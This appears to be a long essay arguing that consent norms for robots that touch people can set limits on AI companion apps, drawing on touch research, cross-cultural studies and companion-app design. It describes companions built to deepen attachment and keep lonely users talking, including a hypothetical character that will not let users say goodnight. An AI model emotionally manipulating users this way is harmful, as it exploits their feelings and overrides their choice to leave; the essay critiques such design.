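# Norms for robot touch as a precedent for limits on emotionally manipulative AI companions

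## Machines that touch and machines that befriend

Social touch is physical contact between people that carries social or emotional meaning, such as a hug or a pat on the arm. For about two decades, engineers have built machines that transmit such contact from one person to another or produce it themselves. AI companions are newer conversational systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. A robot that holds a patient's hand and a chatbot that plays someone's girlfriend differ technically, but both offer a closeness that people normally reserve for each other. Researchers on touch have already asked when a machine may do this and who has to agree. Their answers are a possible starting point for setting limits on AI companions.

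### Touch through a machine and touch by a machine

*Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social touch more broadly, as any direct, real-time contact between people in the same place, including a doctor's palpation and the accidental brush of hands when a barista passes over a coffee. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison with AI companions because it singles out contact that affects people emotionally.

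Mediated social touch is social touch that one person sends to another through a device. For example, two partners might each wear a sleeve on their forearm. When one strokes their own sleeve, sensors register where, and small motors in the other's sleeve, perhaps in another city, vibrate along the same path. In 2013, Huisman and colleagues built a device for sending strokes to the arm, and van Erp and Toet (2015), in *Social touch in human–computer interaction*, list it with others for kisses, handshakes, tickles and massages. They also describe an experiment in which listeners felt more connected to a storyteller when remote squeezes of the upper arm accompanied the speech. Wu and colleagues extend the definition to touch across time as well as distance, since a device that records pressure can replay it later.

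In all these cases a human decides to touch, whereas in robot-initiated touch the robot begins the contact. At a Chinese university, 30 students each talked for 10 to 15 minutes with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, in the role of counsellor. Students disclosed more about themselves and felt more attached to the robot when it lowered its hand onto theirs. The system is one of 11 that Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues found when they searched for robots that combine speech with touch for emotional purposes (*Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, 2026).

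Their review also gives reason for caution about the term, because in nine of the 11 systems a human operator steered the robot or triggered its movements. The only two that ran on their own were HuggieBot, which asks for a hug when someone comes near, and an octopus-shaped prototype called EmoPus. Most of the evidence on robot-initiated touch therefore comes from short laboratory sessions in which an experimenter chose the moment. That evidence is decent on how people react to a robot's touch but poor on what happens when the robot itself chooses when to touch someone.

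### Why touch has emotional force

Human skin has two touch systems. The discriminative system registers pressure, vibration and stretch, and lets a person find a key in a pocket. The other system, which plays no part in telling objects apart, consists of C tactile afferents, nerve fibres in hairy skin that physiologists first reported in humans in the 1990s. These fibres respond most strongly to soft stroking at about 3 to 10 centimetres per second, and their activity closely tracks how pleasant people say the touch is.

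Touch can also reduce stress. Van Erp and Toet collect experiments in which gentle stroking lowered heart rate and blood pressure. Patients whom a nurse touched while explaining an operation were less stressed, by both their own reports and objective measures, than patients the nurse did not touch. Women who held their partner's hand while receiving mild electric shocks showed less threat-related brain activity. Touch can also convey fairly specific emotions. He, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Embodied Emotional Communication*, cite work in which people recognised anger, fear, disgust, love, gratitude, sympathy, happiness and sadness from touches to the forearm, even from a stranger. Couples who cuddle, hold hands and give back-rubs tend to be more satisfied with their relationship, though the causation could run in either direction.

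Nerve fibres are only part of the explanation, however. Van Erp and Toet describe an experiment by Scheele and colleagues in which men took oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, and rated touches that they believed came from a man or a woman. The same female experimenter delivered every touch, but the hormone made the touch more pleasant only when the men believed it came from a woman. Their beliefs about who was touching them affected how the touch felt, and words can create such beliefs.

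The results are less consistent for robots, whose touch can comfort people but does not do so dependably. Bertoni, Klaes and Pilacinski (2024), in *Human–Robot Intimacy*, report a Japanese study in which a robot's patting produced a stronger sense of intimacy than its stroking, which is not what the physiology alone would predict. They suggest that people who want no relationship with a robot respond better to a less personal touch. In two Dutch experiments, a small humanoid robot called NAO laid a hand on people's shoulders during a frightening film. The first, with 39 adults, found no benefit over soothing speech alone. The second, with 67 adults who had all got to know the robot a little beforehand, found lower heart rates and more felt intimacy. Van Erp and Toet warned in 2015 that nobody had yet replicated the key studies on mediated touch and that the field might suffer from publication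 bias.

### What an AI companion is

An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed or used for an ongoing emotional relationship with its user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines companions by their design, as chatbots meant to engage users emotionally, often in intimate social roles. That definition would leave out most of the people in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), which draws on a survey of 467 British and American adults who used text-based AI socially. Of these, 74.9% named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, and only 19.7% named a dedicated app such as Replika or Kindroid. The exact shares deserve little weight because the participants identified themselves as social users. The safety report also acknowledges that some users drift into a relationship with a system they started using for work.

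Both kinds of product use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how it continues, to write replies. Dedicated apps add a character. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five widely used companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Depending on the app, the user can set the character's appearance, gender, age and background story. Memory features let later replies refer to earlier conversations, and synthetic voices and generated images make the character seem more like a person. Replika displays its one character as an animated figure in a room that the user can customise. Its "diary", in the researchers' view, strengthens the illusion that the character stays active while the app is closed. HiWaifu and Linky instead let the user browse a marketplace of characters.

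Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app currency and advertising. Nomi charges a subscription for extra characters. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat, and Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games. Unlike a laboratory testing a haptic sleeve, a company with this kind of income has reason to want users to stay longer and grow fonder of its characters. The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025.

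### How many people use them

Estimates of AI companion use depend heavily on the wording of the question. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counted 27% of American adult internet users as companion users in May 2026. The group included anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Two thirds of the group had used AI for amusement, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. When asked how they saw their chatbot, 31% of the group called it a friend, or about 8% of adult internet users. In the same group, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters.

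A British survey asked more narrowly about companion platforms such as Replika and Character AI. According to *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of respondents had tried one, but nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. The reported frequencies imply that about 9% of the whole sample used a companion at least weekly and 1.5% used one daily. Company figures look far larger. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) notes that the maker of Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025. That total doesn't show how many people came back after the first week.

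AI companionship seems to be more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. These users were lonelier on average, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. The data on children are less precise. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers Americans aged 9 to 17 but does not separate companionship from other chatbot uses, so its headline figure is at best an upper limit on companion use.

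Even by the lowest of these estimates of regular use, AI companions are a mass product. Robots that touch people are far less widespread, and a search of five research databases and other web sources found only 11 that also talk. Yet the discussion of permission is more developed for touching robots than for AI companions.

### Talking robots, plush toys and written hugs

The two technologies have begun to merge. EmoPus combines a language model with soft tentacles that stroke or grasp the user according to the emotion the system detects in their voice. Its builders have not yet reported a study with users. Huggable, a robotic teddy bear for children in hospital, speaks with the disguised voice of a human operator and can return a hug. Howcroft and colleagues report that in a hospital trial, children showed more positive emotion and less sadness with the bear than with a tablet version or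 an ordinary plush toy. Older adults also seem to want robots that combine touch and speech. Those who tried silent robotic pets often attempted to talk to them, and one said that a pet that could not talk would be of little use. Toymakers already sell plush animals with a chatbot inside, so a child can confide in the same toy they cuddle.

Companions without bodies can still describe touch in role-play, where users and characters narrate actions as well as speech, often between asterisks. A reply may consist of a line in which the character hugs the user. This does not stimulate C tactile fibres, so any comfort or unease it causes has to come from its meaning. Van Erp and Toet note that merely seeing touch, even on video, activates brain regions that process bodily sensation, but this does not establish whether reading about touch does the same. The oxytocin experiment is perhaps more relevant.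 If the effect of a real touch depends partly on its meaning, a written hug may keep some of that effect without the physical contact.

### The question, and the kind of precedent

Suppose a robot needs a person's permission to touch them and must stop when told. Does a similar rule apply to a machine that influences a person's feelings through words?

Some of the touch literature suggests that norms for robot touch do not extend to chatbots. Wu and colleagues held workshops with 24 potential users, outside experts and haptics researchers, and identified three problems that set mediated touch apart from new technologies in general. One was how to negotiate consent. They stress that touch is embodied and intimate in a way that the other senses are not. If consent is a special problem of touch, a chatbot does not raise it. Public opinion may lean the same way. Bertoni and colleagues cite a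 study whose participants found an emotional bond with a robot less disturbing than a physical one.

Van Erp and Toet list influence on people's behaviour without their awareness among the ethical risks of touch technology. They have in mind effects such as the "Midas touch", the reported tendency of people to comply or help more after a brief, casual touch. The worry about unnoticed influence also applies to machines that don't touch people. It is less clear whether the same is true of concerns about what Barrow and Haggard call sensory autonomy, a person's ability and right to control what sensations they receive.

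A precedent can be an earlier problem that people have thought through, whose solution applies to a new problem as far as the reasons for it do. Norms for robot touch can be a precedent for limits on AI companions in this sense, but the word could mislead because it also has a legal sense. In law, a precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must follow, or at least consider, because of the authority of the court that made it. Norms for robot touch have no such authority. They are largely guidelines and proposals from researchers, and the legislatures that have adopted limits on AI companions had no duty to consult them.

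Robot touch serves as a precedent for AI companions only in this second sense, so the comparison holds only where the reason for a rule applies to both. For example, if a robot must stop when told because a moving arm can bruise someone, the rule has no bearing on chatbots. But if the reason is that people should decide who comes close to them and for how long, the rule also covers a chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking after they have tried to say goodnight. Anyone who accepts the rule for robots on that ground would need to explain why they reject it for chatbots. If a rule rests on both reasons, only the part based on people's right to decide applies to chatbots.

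## Touch etiquette and how it varies between cultures

Touch etiquette is the mostly unwritten set of rules on who may touch whom, where, when and how. It is an obvious source of norms for robots that touch people. But etiquette is partly local, and if it differed completely from one country to the next, there would be no common norm to carry over from robots to AI companions.

### What a touch norm consists of

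Where people allow someone to touch them depends on their relationship with that person. *Topography of social touching depends on emotional bonds between humans* (Suvilehto, Glerean and colleagues, 2015) measured this in 1,368 people from Finland, France, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants saw front and back outlines of a body with a word for someone in their life, such as an aunt or a friend, and coloured the areas that person could touch. Partners could touch almost anywhere, close relatives and friends mainly the head and upper torso, and strangers only the hands. Gender also mattered, since a sister could touch more of the participant's body than a brother could. How recently participants had seen the person made almost no difference, which suggests that the limits depend on the bond rather than on familiarity.

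Touch norms also depend on setting, status and purpose, though researchers have measured these less thoroughly. He et al. note that a man and a woman who are close may hug or kiss on the cheek in English-speaking countries, but that Chinese custom does not include this in public. In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot*, Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues (2026) review literature reporting that the social status of the person touched affects what a touch means. They add that a robot's role, such as caregiver, patient or companion, shifts the limits of acceptable contact. Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) surveyed 163 people online about a robot caregiver and found that respondents preferred touch that performed a physical task to touch meant as comfort.

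A robot's touch can have its intended effect and still break a norm. In a study by Law and Scheutz, observers found a robot more trustworthy and comforting when it touched someone, but also more inappropriate. The touch seemed even more inappropriate if it followed a handshake. A designer who measured only trust would have missed that observers found the touch inappropriate.

### Ten rules for agents that touch

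*The Ten Rules of Touch* (van Erp, 2012) was an early attempt to write down rules for touch by machines. Van Erp addressed designers of "social agents", meaning robots and on-screen characters, and argued that touch would make these agents better at conveying emotion, building trust and changing behaviour. His rules therefore mix advice on protecting the person with advice on making touch effective. He did not sort them into these two groups, but most fit fairly clearly into one.

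| Rule | What it asks of the designer | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Don't hurt the user | Follow technical standards and never cause harm | Protection |
| 2. Touch for information differs from touch for emotion | Imitate natural human touch when conveying emotion | Effectiveness |
| 3. Meaning depends on social, cultural and individual differences | Design for the intended users and test with them | Both |
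| 4. Touch has explicit and implicit meanings | Anticipate unwanted effects on behaviour | Protection |
| 5. Meaning depends on context | Leave touch out where the context is missing, ambiguous or wrong | Both |
| 6. Touch is especially good for intimate emotions | Use touch for these above all | Effectiveness |
| 7. Touch suits proactive agents better than reactive ones | Favour touch by agents that act unprompted | Effectiveness |
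| 8. Touch conveys several dimensions of emotion | Repeat or strengthen a touch to show intensity | Effectiveness |
| 9. Touch affects team performance and bonding | Consider how touch works in groups | Effectiveness |
| 10. Touch is not always profitable | Avoid inappropriate touch, above all with people who dislike contact | Protection |

None of the ten rules requires an agent to ask before touching or to stop on request. Rule 7 even favours touch that the person did not ask for. Van Erp based it on two studies. In one, users found touch more appropriate from proactive agents than from reactive ones. In the other, people had stronger sensory and emotional responses to stimuli they received passively. He cautiously concluded that people don't seem to object to agents that initiate touch. But a stronger response is also a reason for more care. Applied to a companion app, the rule would recommend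 that the character write first, and a company that wants more engagement would have an incentive to do this whether or not its users welcomed the messages.

Rule 3 draws on Cranny-Francis, who calls a society's rules on touch its "tactile regime". She says newcomers must learn it early to live comfortably in an unfamiliar culture, and that those who fail risk being rejected as outsiders and may seriously offend people. Van Erp expects robots that behave like "touch aliens" to run the same risks.

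Three years later, in *Social touch in human–computer interaction*, van Erp and Toet still treated touch etiquette for machines as something researchers had yet to develop. They asked how it could account for culture, gender, attitudes to robots and how much a person likes being touched. They also raised the threat of physical abuse "at a distance", which human etiquette never had to cover. Their review suggests that people apply some of the existing etiquette to new devices. Users consider touch through a device appropriate only between people who are already close, and it can make strangers uncomfortable.

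### What differs between countries

Researchers often divide the world into contact and noncontact cultures. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) gives the usual grouping, with Arabs, Latin Americans and southern Europeans as contact cultures and Asians, North Americans and northern Europeans as noncontact. The touch maps fit this division poorly. Finns allowed touch on more of the body than Italians did, which surprised the touch-map study's Finnish and Italian researchers. The British were the most reserved of the five nations. In every country, however, the touchable area grew steadily with the strength of the emotional bond, and at a similar rate.

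Because five European countries are a narrow base for a claim about humanity, Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching*, compared 386 British people with 255 Japanese people. Excluding partners, Japanese participants allowed touch on slightly more of the body on average (17% against 15%), but British participants expected to enjoy touch more from nearly everyone they were asked about. British participants also allowed more touch from their partners and gave male strangers more access to their hands. Japanese participants gave female relatives more access to their legs and bottom, perhaps because female relatives in Japan often help to look after children. Japanese women distinguished much more sharply between male and female touchers than Japanese men or British people of either sex did.

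The most useful result for a general norm is that nationality explained only 0.4% of the variation in touchable area. Expected pleasantness explained 11.3% and emotional bond 8.6%, so the three factors together explained about 20%. In the 2015 study, the bond explained 54%, but that figure rests on averages for each kind of relationship, which remove the differences between individuals. When the researchers averaged the British and Japanese answers by relationship, the three factors explained 85%. Part of the unexplained variation in the individual answers must be noise from people colouring figures with a mouse, but some of it is presumably real. A designer who knew only a user's nationality would know very little about what touch that user accepts.

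Habits differ far more than these permissions do. In *Affective Interpersonal Touch in Close Relationships*, Sorokowska, Saluja and colleagues (2021) asked more than 14,000 people in 45 countries whether they had embraced, stroked, kissed or hugged their partner, friends or youngest child in the previous week. According to Sorokowska's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, about 2% of participants in Italy, Estonia, Romania, Spain and Mexico had not touched their partner at all that week, compared with almost 16% in the United States, more than 20% in Uganda and 43% in China. People used more kinds of touch in warmer, less conservative and less religious countries. Within countries, younger people, women and liberals also used more kinds. Everywhere, partners and children received the most affectionate touch.

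The amount of touch therefore varies widely, but its link to closeness varies much less. *I wanna hold your hand* reports a small parallel from an exploratory comparison. Arabic-speaking participants rated every type of touch higher than Hebrew-speaking participants did, but language made no difference to the general preference for handholding over stroking. The touch maps also have an important limit, because they record what people say they would accept, and nobody observed whether they behave that way.

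### Robots abroad

Few robot studies compare how people in different countries respond to being touched. Much of the evidence comes from single groups. *The persuasive power of robot touch*, for example, studied European undergraduates and warns that its results may not hold elsewhere. Howcroft and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how culture affects acceptance of robots that combine speech with touch, though they cite an experiment in which Arab and German participants preferred different distances from a robot.

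People seem to prefer familiar greetings, which are closely related to touch. Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction*, staged video calls for 36 participants in Egypt and 25 in Japan. In one call, a humanoid robot bowed, greeted them in Japanese and introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent. In the other, the same robot in different colours raised its hand, greeted them in Arabic and spoke English with an Arabic accent. Egyptian participants preferred the Arabic version and felt uncomfortable with the Japanese one, and the reverse was true of Japanese participants. Because gesture, language and accent changed together, the experiment cannot show how much the gesture mattered.

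National stereotypes are a poor substitute for such tests. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* that Germans were more willing than Japanese people to accept cleaning robots around them in public, despite Japan's reputation for loving robots. In an older six-country survey described in *Designing for culturally responsive social robots*, Japanese participants worried most about the effects of robots on society.

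Designers could ask a language model to adapt a robot's touch to each culture. Ren and Belpaeme (2025) tried this in *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now long outdated. They asked the models to describe touches to the forearm that would express 12 emotions in a Chinese, a Belgian or an unspecified setting. Ninety people read the descriptions, guessed the emotion and judged whether the touch was appropriate. Both Chinese and Belgian readers recognised six of the 12 emotions better than chance when the touches matched their own culture. With the other culture's touches, Belgians recognised one emotion and Chinese readers two.

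The models had picked up something about culture, but they also made mistakes that cultural tailoring did not fix. Neither group of readers could recognize pride, envy or embarrassment. Readers most often interpreted touches meant to express happiness or sadness as love, even when the touches were written for their own culture. They also called many of the gestures too intimate or unnatural, such as a robot running its fingertips lightly down a person's arm from elbow to hand. Both groups were much warier of being touched by a robot than of touching one. They judged 29% of the robot-to-human touches written for their own culture inappropriate, compared with only about 12% when a human touched a robot. For robot-to-human touches written for the other culture, the share rose to 40% among Belgian readers and 35% among Chinese readers.

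The study is weak evidence about robots because nobody was physically touched. The prompts also set no strict social limits, and everyone answered in English, which was not the first language of either group. The lack of physical contact matters less for chat companions, because the touches in their role-play are written descriptions too.

### Praise, feeling and closeness in companions

Users also judge an AI companion's words by etiquette, including how soon it may use a pet name, how freely it may praise and how openly it may show longing or hurt. Little research compares these norms across countries for chat companions, so the closest evidence comes from studies of sociable robots. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* describes an experiment in which Chinese and Korean participants engaged more with a robot than Germans did and found it more likeable and trustworthy. The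 Germans preferred robots as tools rather than companions. These results don't establish a general East Asian fondness for artificial companions. Korean parents were less resistant to robot tutors than parents in Japan or Spain, but in a different survey Korean students held rather negative views of robots' social influence.

The closest evidence on flattery concerns feedback. Fischer and Depka Prondzinska (2020) used robots to study delicate moments in conversation and found systematic differences in how people give feedback in Danish, German and Polish, and in how they deliver bad news in Danish, German and English. If politeness differs this much between neighbouring countries, the same compliment from a chatbot could pass for good manners in one and flattery in another. Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, point out that people also share many nonverbal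 cues only within a culture or a generation, and they advise designers to choose cues for both. Designers of a companion with a voice or an animated face therefore cannot assume that a sigh or a wounded look will mean the same thing everywhere.

Etiquette offers less protection with AI companions than it does between people. Human touch norms allow more contact between people who are closer, but an AI companion has no settled place among relatives, friends and strangers. Its place depends on how close the user feels, and its maker can design it to increase that feeling. A norm that permits intimacy on the basis of closeness therefore cannot restrain a product that first creates the closeness. Even a brief exercise with a robot can change how close people feel to it. In the study by Ren and colleagues, people expressed emotions by touching a humanoid robot called iCub, which did not touch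 them back. They felt closer to it afterwards, and around 30% reported a change in how they saw their relationship with it.

### One companion in two countries

Suppose a company sells a romantic AI companion in Britain and Japan. In the Japanese edition, the companion never ends a conversation first. When the user says goodnight, it replies that it doesn't want to let go. British testers find this clingy. The company answers that the behaviour is courteous in Japan and that a rule against it would impose British manners on Japanese users.

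At Japanese fan events, people queue to shake hands with pop idols, and the idols do not let go first because fans might find that rude. Onishi, Ogawa and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied, visible, and courteous*, built this courtesy into a robotic hand attached to a screen that showed a virtual idol. The hand released 11 participants when they let go, but kept holding another 11 after they had tried to let go. Some in the second group had to pull free by force. That group took an average of 5.4 seconds to get away after the idol had announced the end of the conversation, compared with 2.4 seconds for the first group, and reported feeling more intimacy with the idol.

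But the robot did not reproduce the custom. A human idol waits for the fan to let go, which leaves the decision with the fan, and event staff end the handshake if neither does. A robot hand that grips someone who is pulling away takes that decision from them. The higher intimacy rating does not show whether participants wanted this, because the scale measured only how close they felt. According to He and colleagues, the custom in the English-speaking world is a brief clasp and an immediate release. The two customs differ on who should let go first, but neither allows a person to hold on to someone who is trying to leave.

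The same distinction resolves much of the companion case. The Japanese character can wait for the user to say goodbye and can express regret when they do, but it cannot keep them in the conversation after that. The company can also vary pet names, compliments and written hugs between the two countries without affecting the user's ability to end the conversation.

The sentence about not wanting to let go is a harder problem. One user may take it as a pleasant formula and another as emotional pressure, so a list of banned phrases would probably be wrong in at least one of the two countries. A limit based on a phrase's effect would avoid this, but the company or a regulator would have to test it with users in each country, much as van Erp's third rule recommends, which costs more and makes the limit less predictable. A separate setting for each country would not be enough either. Nationality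 explained so little of what British and Japanese people accept that a national default would suit many users badly, and the user's own preference should override it.

### The objection from cultural relativity

Habits of touch differ greatly between countries, but the evidence so far suggests that people in different countries permit touch on a similar principle. This partly answers the relativist objection that rules about closeness are local conventions, that nobody stands outside all of them, and that a general limit on AI companions merely exports the conventions of the country that wrote it. However, the maps cover only five European countries and Japan, and Suvilehto and colleagues say their findings do not extend to the world's other major cultures. The 45-country survey covers many more countries, but it recorded what people did, not what they would permit.

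Whether cultures agree on a limit does not settle whether the limit is justified. A society's tactile regime determines what gives offence there, but a practice can harm people without offending them. Some companion users, for example, may enjoy flattery that their culture considers polite and still be worse off for it. Finding out whether they are requires evidence of how the flattery affects them.

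The relativist has a better argument against the idea that each person should decide who comes close to them. In some traditions, parents, elders or spouses have a say in this, so a limit based on individual choice is not culturally neutral. The touch maps cannot settle the dispute because they are based on asking each participant where others may touch them, which already assumes that permission is the participant's to give. The case for individual choice has to rest on moral argument, which some people will reject.

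The limit on AI companions, however, does not require the full principle. A family that claims authority over a daughter's friendships bases that claim on kinship and responsibility for her. A software company has neither, so a tradition that gives her parents a say is no reason to let the company overrule her when she wants to stop talking to its companion.

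## Consent to contact that a machine begins

Van Erp's ten rules for machines that touch left out permission. Later writers on touch have focused on it, and their conclusions are directly relevant to AI companions that send the first message.

### Why being touched is different from touching

Barrow and Haggard set out the argument most fully in *The Ethics of Digital Touch*. They define digital touch as any sensation that a device produces by stimulating the surface of the body, from the buzz of a smartwatch to the pressure of a full-body suit. They start from the difference between touching and being touched. Running a hand along a shelf raises no more ethical questions than looking around the room, but if the hand meets another person's body, that person receives a sensation they may not want.

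The second step is the right to sensory autonomy, or control over one's own sensations. People exercise it when they wear earplugs against a neighbour's music or move away from a smelly chip shop. The right has limits, since airline passengers have to sit through the safety briefing. It is also of little use to someone who has no means of exercising it. People can close their eyes, plug their ears or hold their nose, but their skin is "always on", in Barrow and Haggard's phrase. Their only defence is to move away from whatever is touching them, which is difficult when the device is strapped to the body. Because people cannot block an unwanted touch as it arrives, they need control over whether it happens at all, so the device needs their consent.

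The contrast with hearing is partly a matter of degree, because a shout arrives before anyone can cover their ears. A chatbot's words do not press on anyone's skin, which is a serious objection to extending the argument to companions, but their messages often do arrive as a touch. Barrow and Haggard count a mobile phone's vibration as digital touch, and they cite research linking such alerts to poorer attention. When a companion app buzzes the phone in someone's pocket, a machine has touched that person without being asked.

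### Why switching on is not enough

Barrow and Haggard use three notions of consent. Permissive consent releases others from a duty. A patient who agrees to an examination, for example, releases the doctor from the duty not to touch them. Informed consent also requires the patient to understand what the examination will involve. Ongoing consent must hold throughout the examination, and the patient can withdraw it partway through.

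Informed consent to touch is especially difficult because nobody can feel what another person feels. A designer cannot fully tell new users how a touch will feel to them, and can only compare it with something familiar.

Agreeing once, when the device is switched on, also covers too little. Someone who puts on a haptic vest to feel taps on the shoulder has not agreed to a stroke down the back. Barrow and Haggard conclude that a device with many sensations cannot assume "global consent" and should keep checking in with the user about each type. The wearer may not even have switched it on willingly, since a controlling partner could have forced them to. But people who set a vibrating alert on a watch know roughly what will happen later, and that expectation makes the buzz acceptable without asking again.

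TU Dresden's *Evaluation of the Ethics of Digital Touch* (2026) objects that repeated requests for consent would be impractical. In shooting games, a haptic vest vibrates to show where a bullet came from, and a consent prompt before every hit would ruin the game. Phone owners would not answer a prompt before every buzz either. The essay argues that it would be better to have settings that limit the kinds of stimulation and an easy way to turn them all off.

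This is a good objection to asking before every touch, but Barrow and Haggard want consent only for each type of sensation. A player who chooses the vest for a shooting game has agreed to simulated hits. If the same vest began to caress the player between rounds, the earlier agreement would not cover it. A menu of permitted sensations could satisfy both sides, as long as they all start switched off.

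### A robot nurse that gave its reasons

Roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested how people respond when a robot explains its touch. They had 56 students lie, one at a time, in a bed in a simulated hospital room beside Cody, a human-sized robot. Nobody had told the students that it would touch them. Cody reached out, lowered a towel-covered hand onto the student's forearm, wiped along it and back, and withdrew. Only the speech varied. Half the students heard that the robot was cleaning them, and the other half heard words of comfort: "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." In each half, 14 students heard the speech before the touch and 14 heard it afterwards.

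The stated purpose of the touch made a large difference. Ten of the 28 students in the comfort group agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning group. On a seven-point scale, students rated the cleaning touch 4.8 for necessity and the comforting touch 2.9. This fits the online survey by Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo, in which people also preferred practical touch from a robot caregiver.

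People evidently care what a touch is for. But the cleaning was only simulated, and the students accepted the touch more readily because of what the robot said about it. A company could exploit this by having its machine give whatever reason people like best. Requiring a machine to state the purpose of a touch therefore does little good unless the stated purpose is true.

On nine of the 11 measures, students responded less well when the robot spoke before touching them, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the warning to help. These students reported being more worked up, the only difference that remained significant after correcting for the number of measures. There was weaker evidence that they had fewer positive feelings and a stronger wish that the robot had not touched them. Some said the voice had startled them. Measurements of finger sweat suggested that the arm's slow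 approach, which took about seven seconds, had already served as a warning.

This is not clear evidence against a rule of asking first, because Cody never asked. It spoke and then went ahead, without inviting the student to refuse. In the comfort condition, the supposed warning did not mention touch. When the researchers asked how to make the experience more comfortable, 11 of the 28 students who had received no warning said they would have liked one.

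Even a clear finding that people enjoy unannounced touch more would not show that robots can touch people without asking. The purpose of asking is to let people who object prevent the touch, and average comfort does not measure whether they can. The experiment does offer a lesson about how to ask, since a sudden voice from a silent machine is itself an intrusion, while a slow, visible approach gives people time to pull away. The participants were healthy students, mostly engineers, so patients may respond differently.

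All 56 students let the robot Cody touch them a second time, including the 11 who had just said they would have preferred that it not touch them. Going along with a touch is therefore poor evidence of wanting it.

### When asking is unnecessary or odd

People often touch each other without asking, and a robot that asked before every touch would be hard to tolerate. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) looked for principles in the law on deliberate civil wrongs such as battery, where consent is a common defence. They distinguish several forms of consent, and the last column of the table extends their scheme from robots to AI companions.

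| Form of consent | Meaning | Example between people | Possible counterpart in a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing, and shows it in words or conduct | A restaurant guest holds out his arms so that the host can take his coat | The user asks for a message every morning |
| Apparent | The person is not willing, but the other reasonably believes they are | A handshake with someone who secretly dislikes touch | The user cheerfully answers messages they do not want |
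| Presumed | The person has not agreed, but would if asked | A tap on a stranger's shoulder to ask for directions | A notice that a paid subscription is about to renew |
| Constructive | The law overrides the person's objection | A police officer keeps a driver at the scene of an accident | Probably none in ordinary use |
| Reluctant | The person goes along without wanting to | A taxi passenger silently endures a route with painful memories | The user keeps chatting so as not to hurt the character |

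Sometimes there is no time to ask permission, as when someone pushes a child out of the path of a car. Asking can also be a burden, and a care robot that sought approval for every movement of its arm would be worse at its job. In other cases, asking gives offence. Sarathy and colleagues describe a hospital cleaner who clears away a patient's empty food containers, which needs no permission. Asking whether to throw out the get-well cards too would be inappropriate, because the cleaner should already know not to. Similarly, a good waiter can tell from the position of the cutlery whether to clear a plate, instead of asking each time.

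Presumed consent needs a justification, for example that the contact was minor and customary. People can revoke their consent or attach conditions to it, and it does not count if they were pressured into giving it or lacked the capacity to give it.

A companion's maker would most naturally claim the exception for custom, since friends text each other without asking. But friendship is mutual, and Barrow and Haggard regard mutual touch as less worrying than touch that a system sends to a user who can only receive it. A companion app can interrupt a user's evening without being open to interruption itself. Companies also cannot show that a practice is customary merely by engaging in it, though a custom may eventually develop among users.

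### Permission built into a device

Remote touch between people raises the same problem in a simpler form, because a human decides to send the touch and the device only has to handle permission. Ley and Rambukkana (2021), in *Touching at a Distance*, argued that products such as remote kissing devices and touch bracelets need their own ethics of consent. *Designing consensual mediated social touch interactions* (2025) notes that such products are already on sale without any standard for ensuring consent. The researchers used fieldwork and two focus groups to identify situations in which a remote touch would be intrusive. They then equipped a pair of haptic sleeves with three protocols for reducing intrusiveness. The protocols varied in how well they worked, but users found each helpful to some degree and wanted to customise them instead of accepting a fixed procedure.

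In a smaller experiment, *How can I touch you?*, Van Doorn (2022) gave five pairs of participants a wearable device with status, snooze and voicemail modes, and compared it with a version without these protections. Van Doorn found no statistical difference in how intrusive the touches felt, though five pairs are too few to rule one out. Van Doorn suggested that part of the intrusion might come from feeling obliged to react. If so, delaying a touch would not remove that part, because the recipient would still feel obliged to respond later.

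Consent was also a central worry in the 2026 workshops on mediated touch. Participants expected people to harass others with unwanted touches, as they already do with unwanted texts and pictures, and one feared assaults "at scale". They also recognized that consent between people is often tacit. One outside expert pointed out that a friend who pats someone on the back after a success does not ask first, because the situation makes the gesture welcome. Someone sending a touch from a distance sees much less of the situation. Another expert noted that a jury may consider what steps a defendant took to find out whether the other person was consenting. By that standard, a remote sender should do more to check for consent.

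Wu and colleagues report that some of the haptics researchers imagined an AI between the two people that would filter out unacceptable touches. This could help when one person is harassing another. In a companion app, however, the company filtering the messages would also be sending them.

### Sign-up terms and messages nobody asked for

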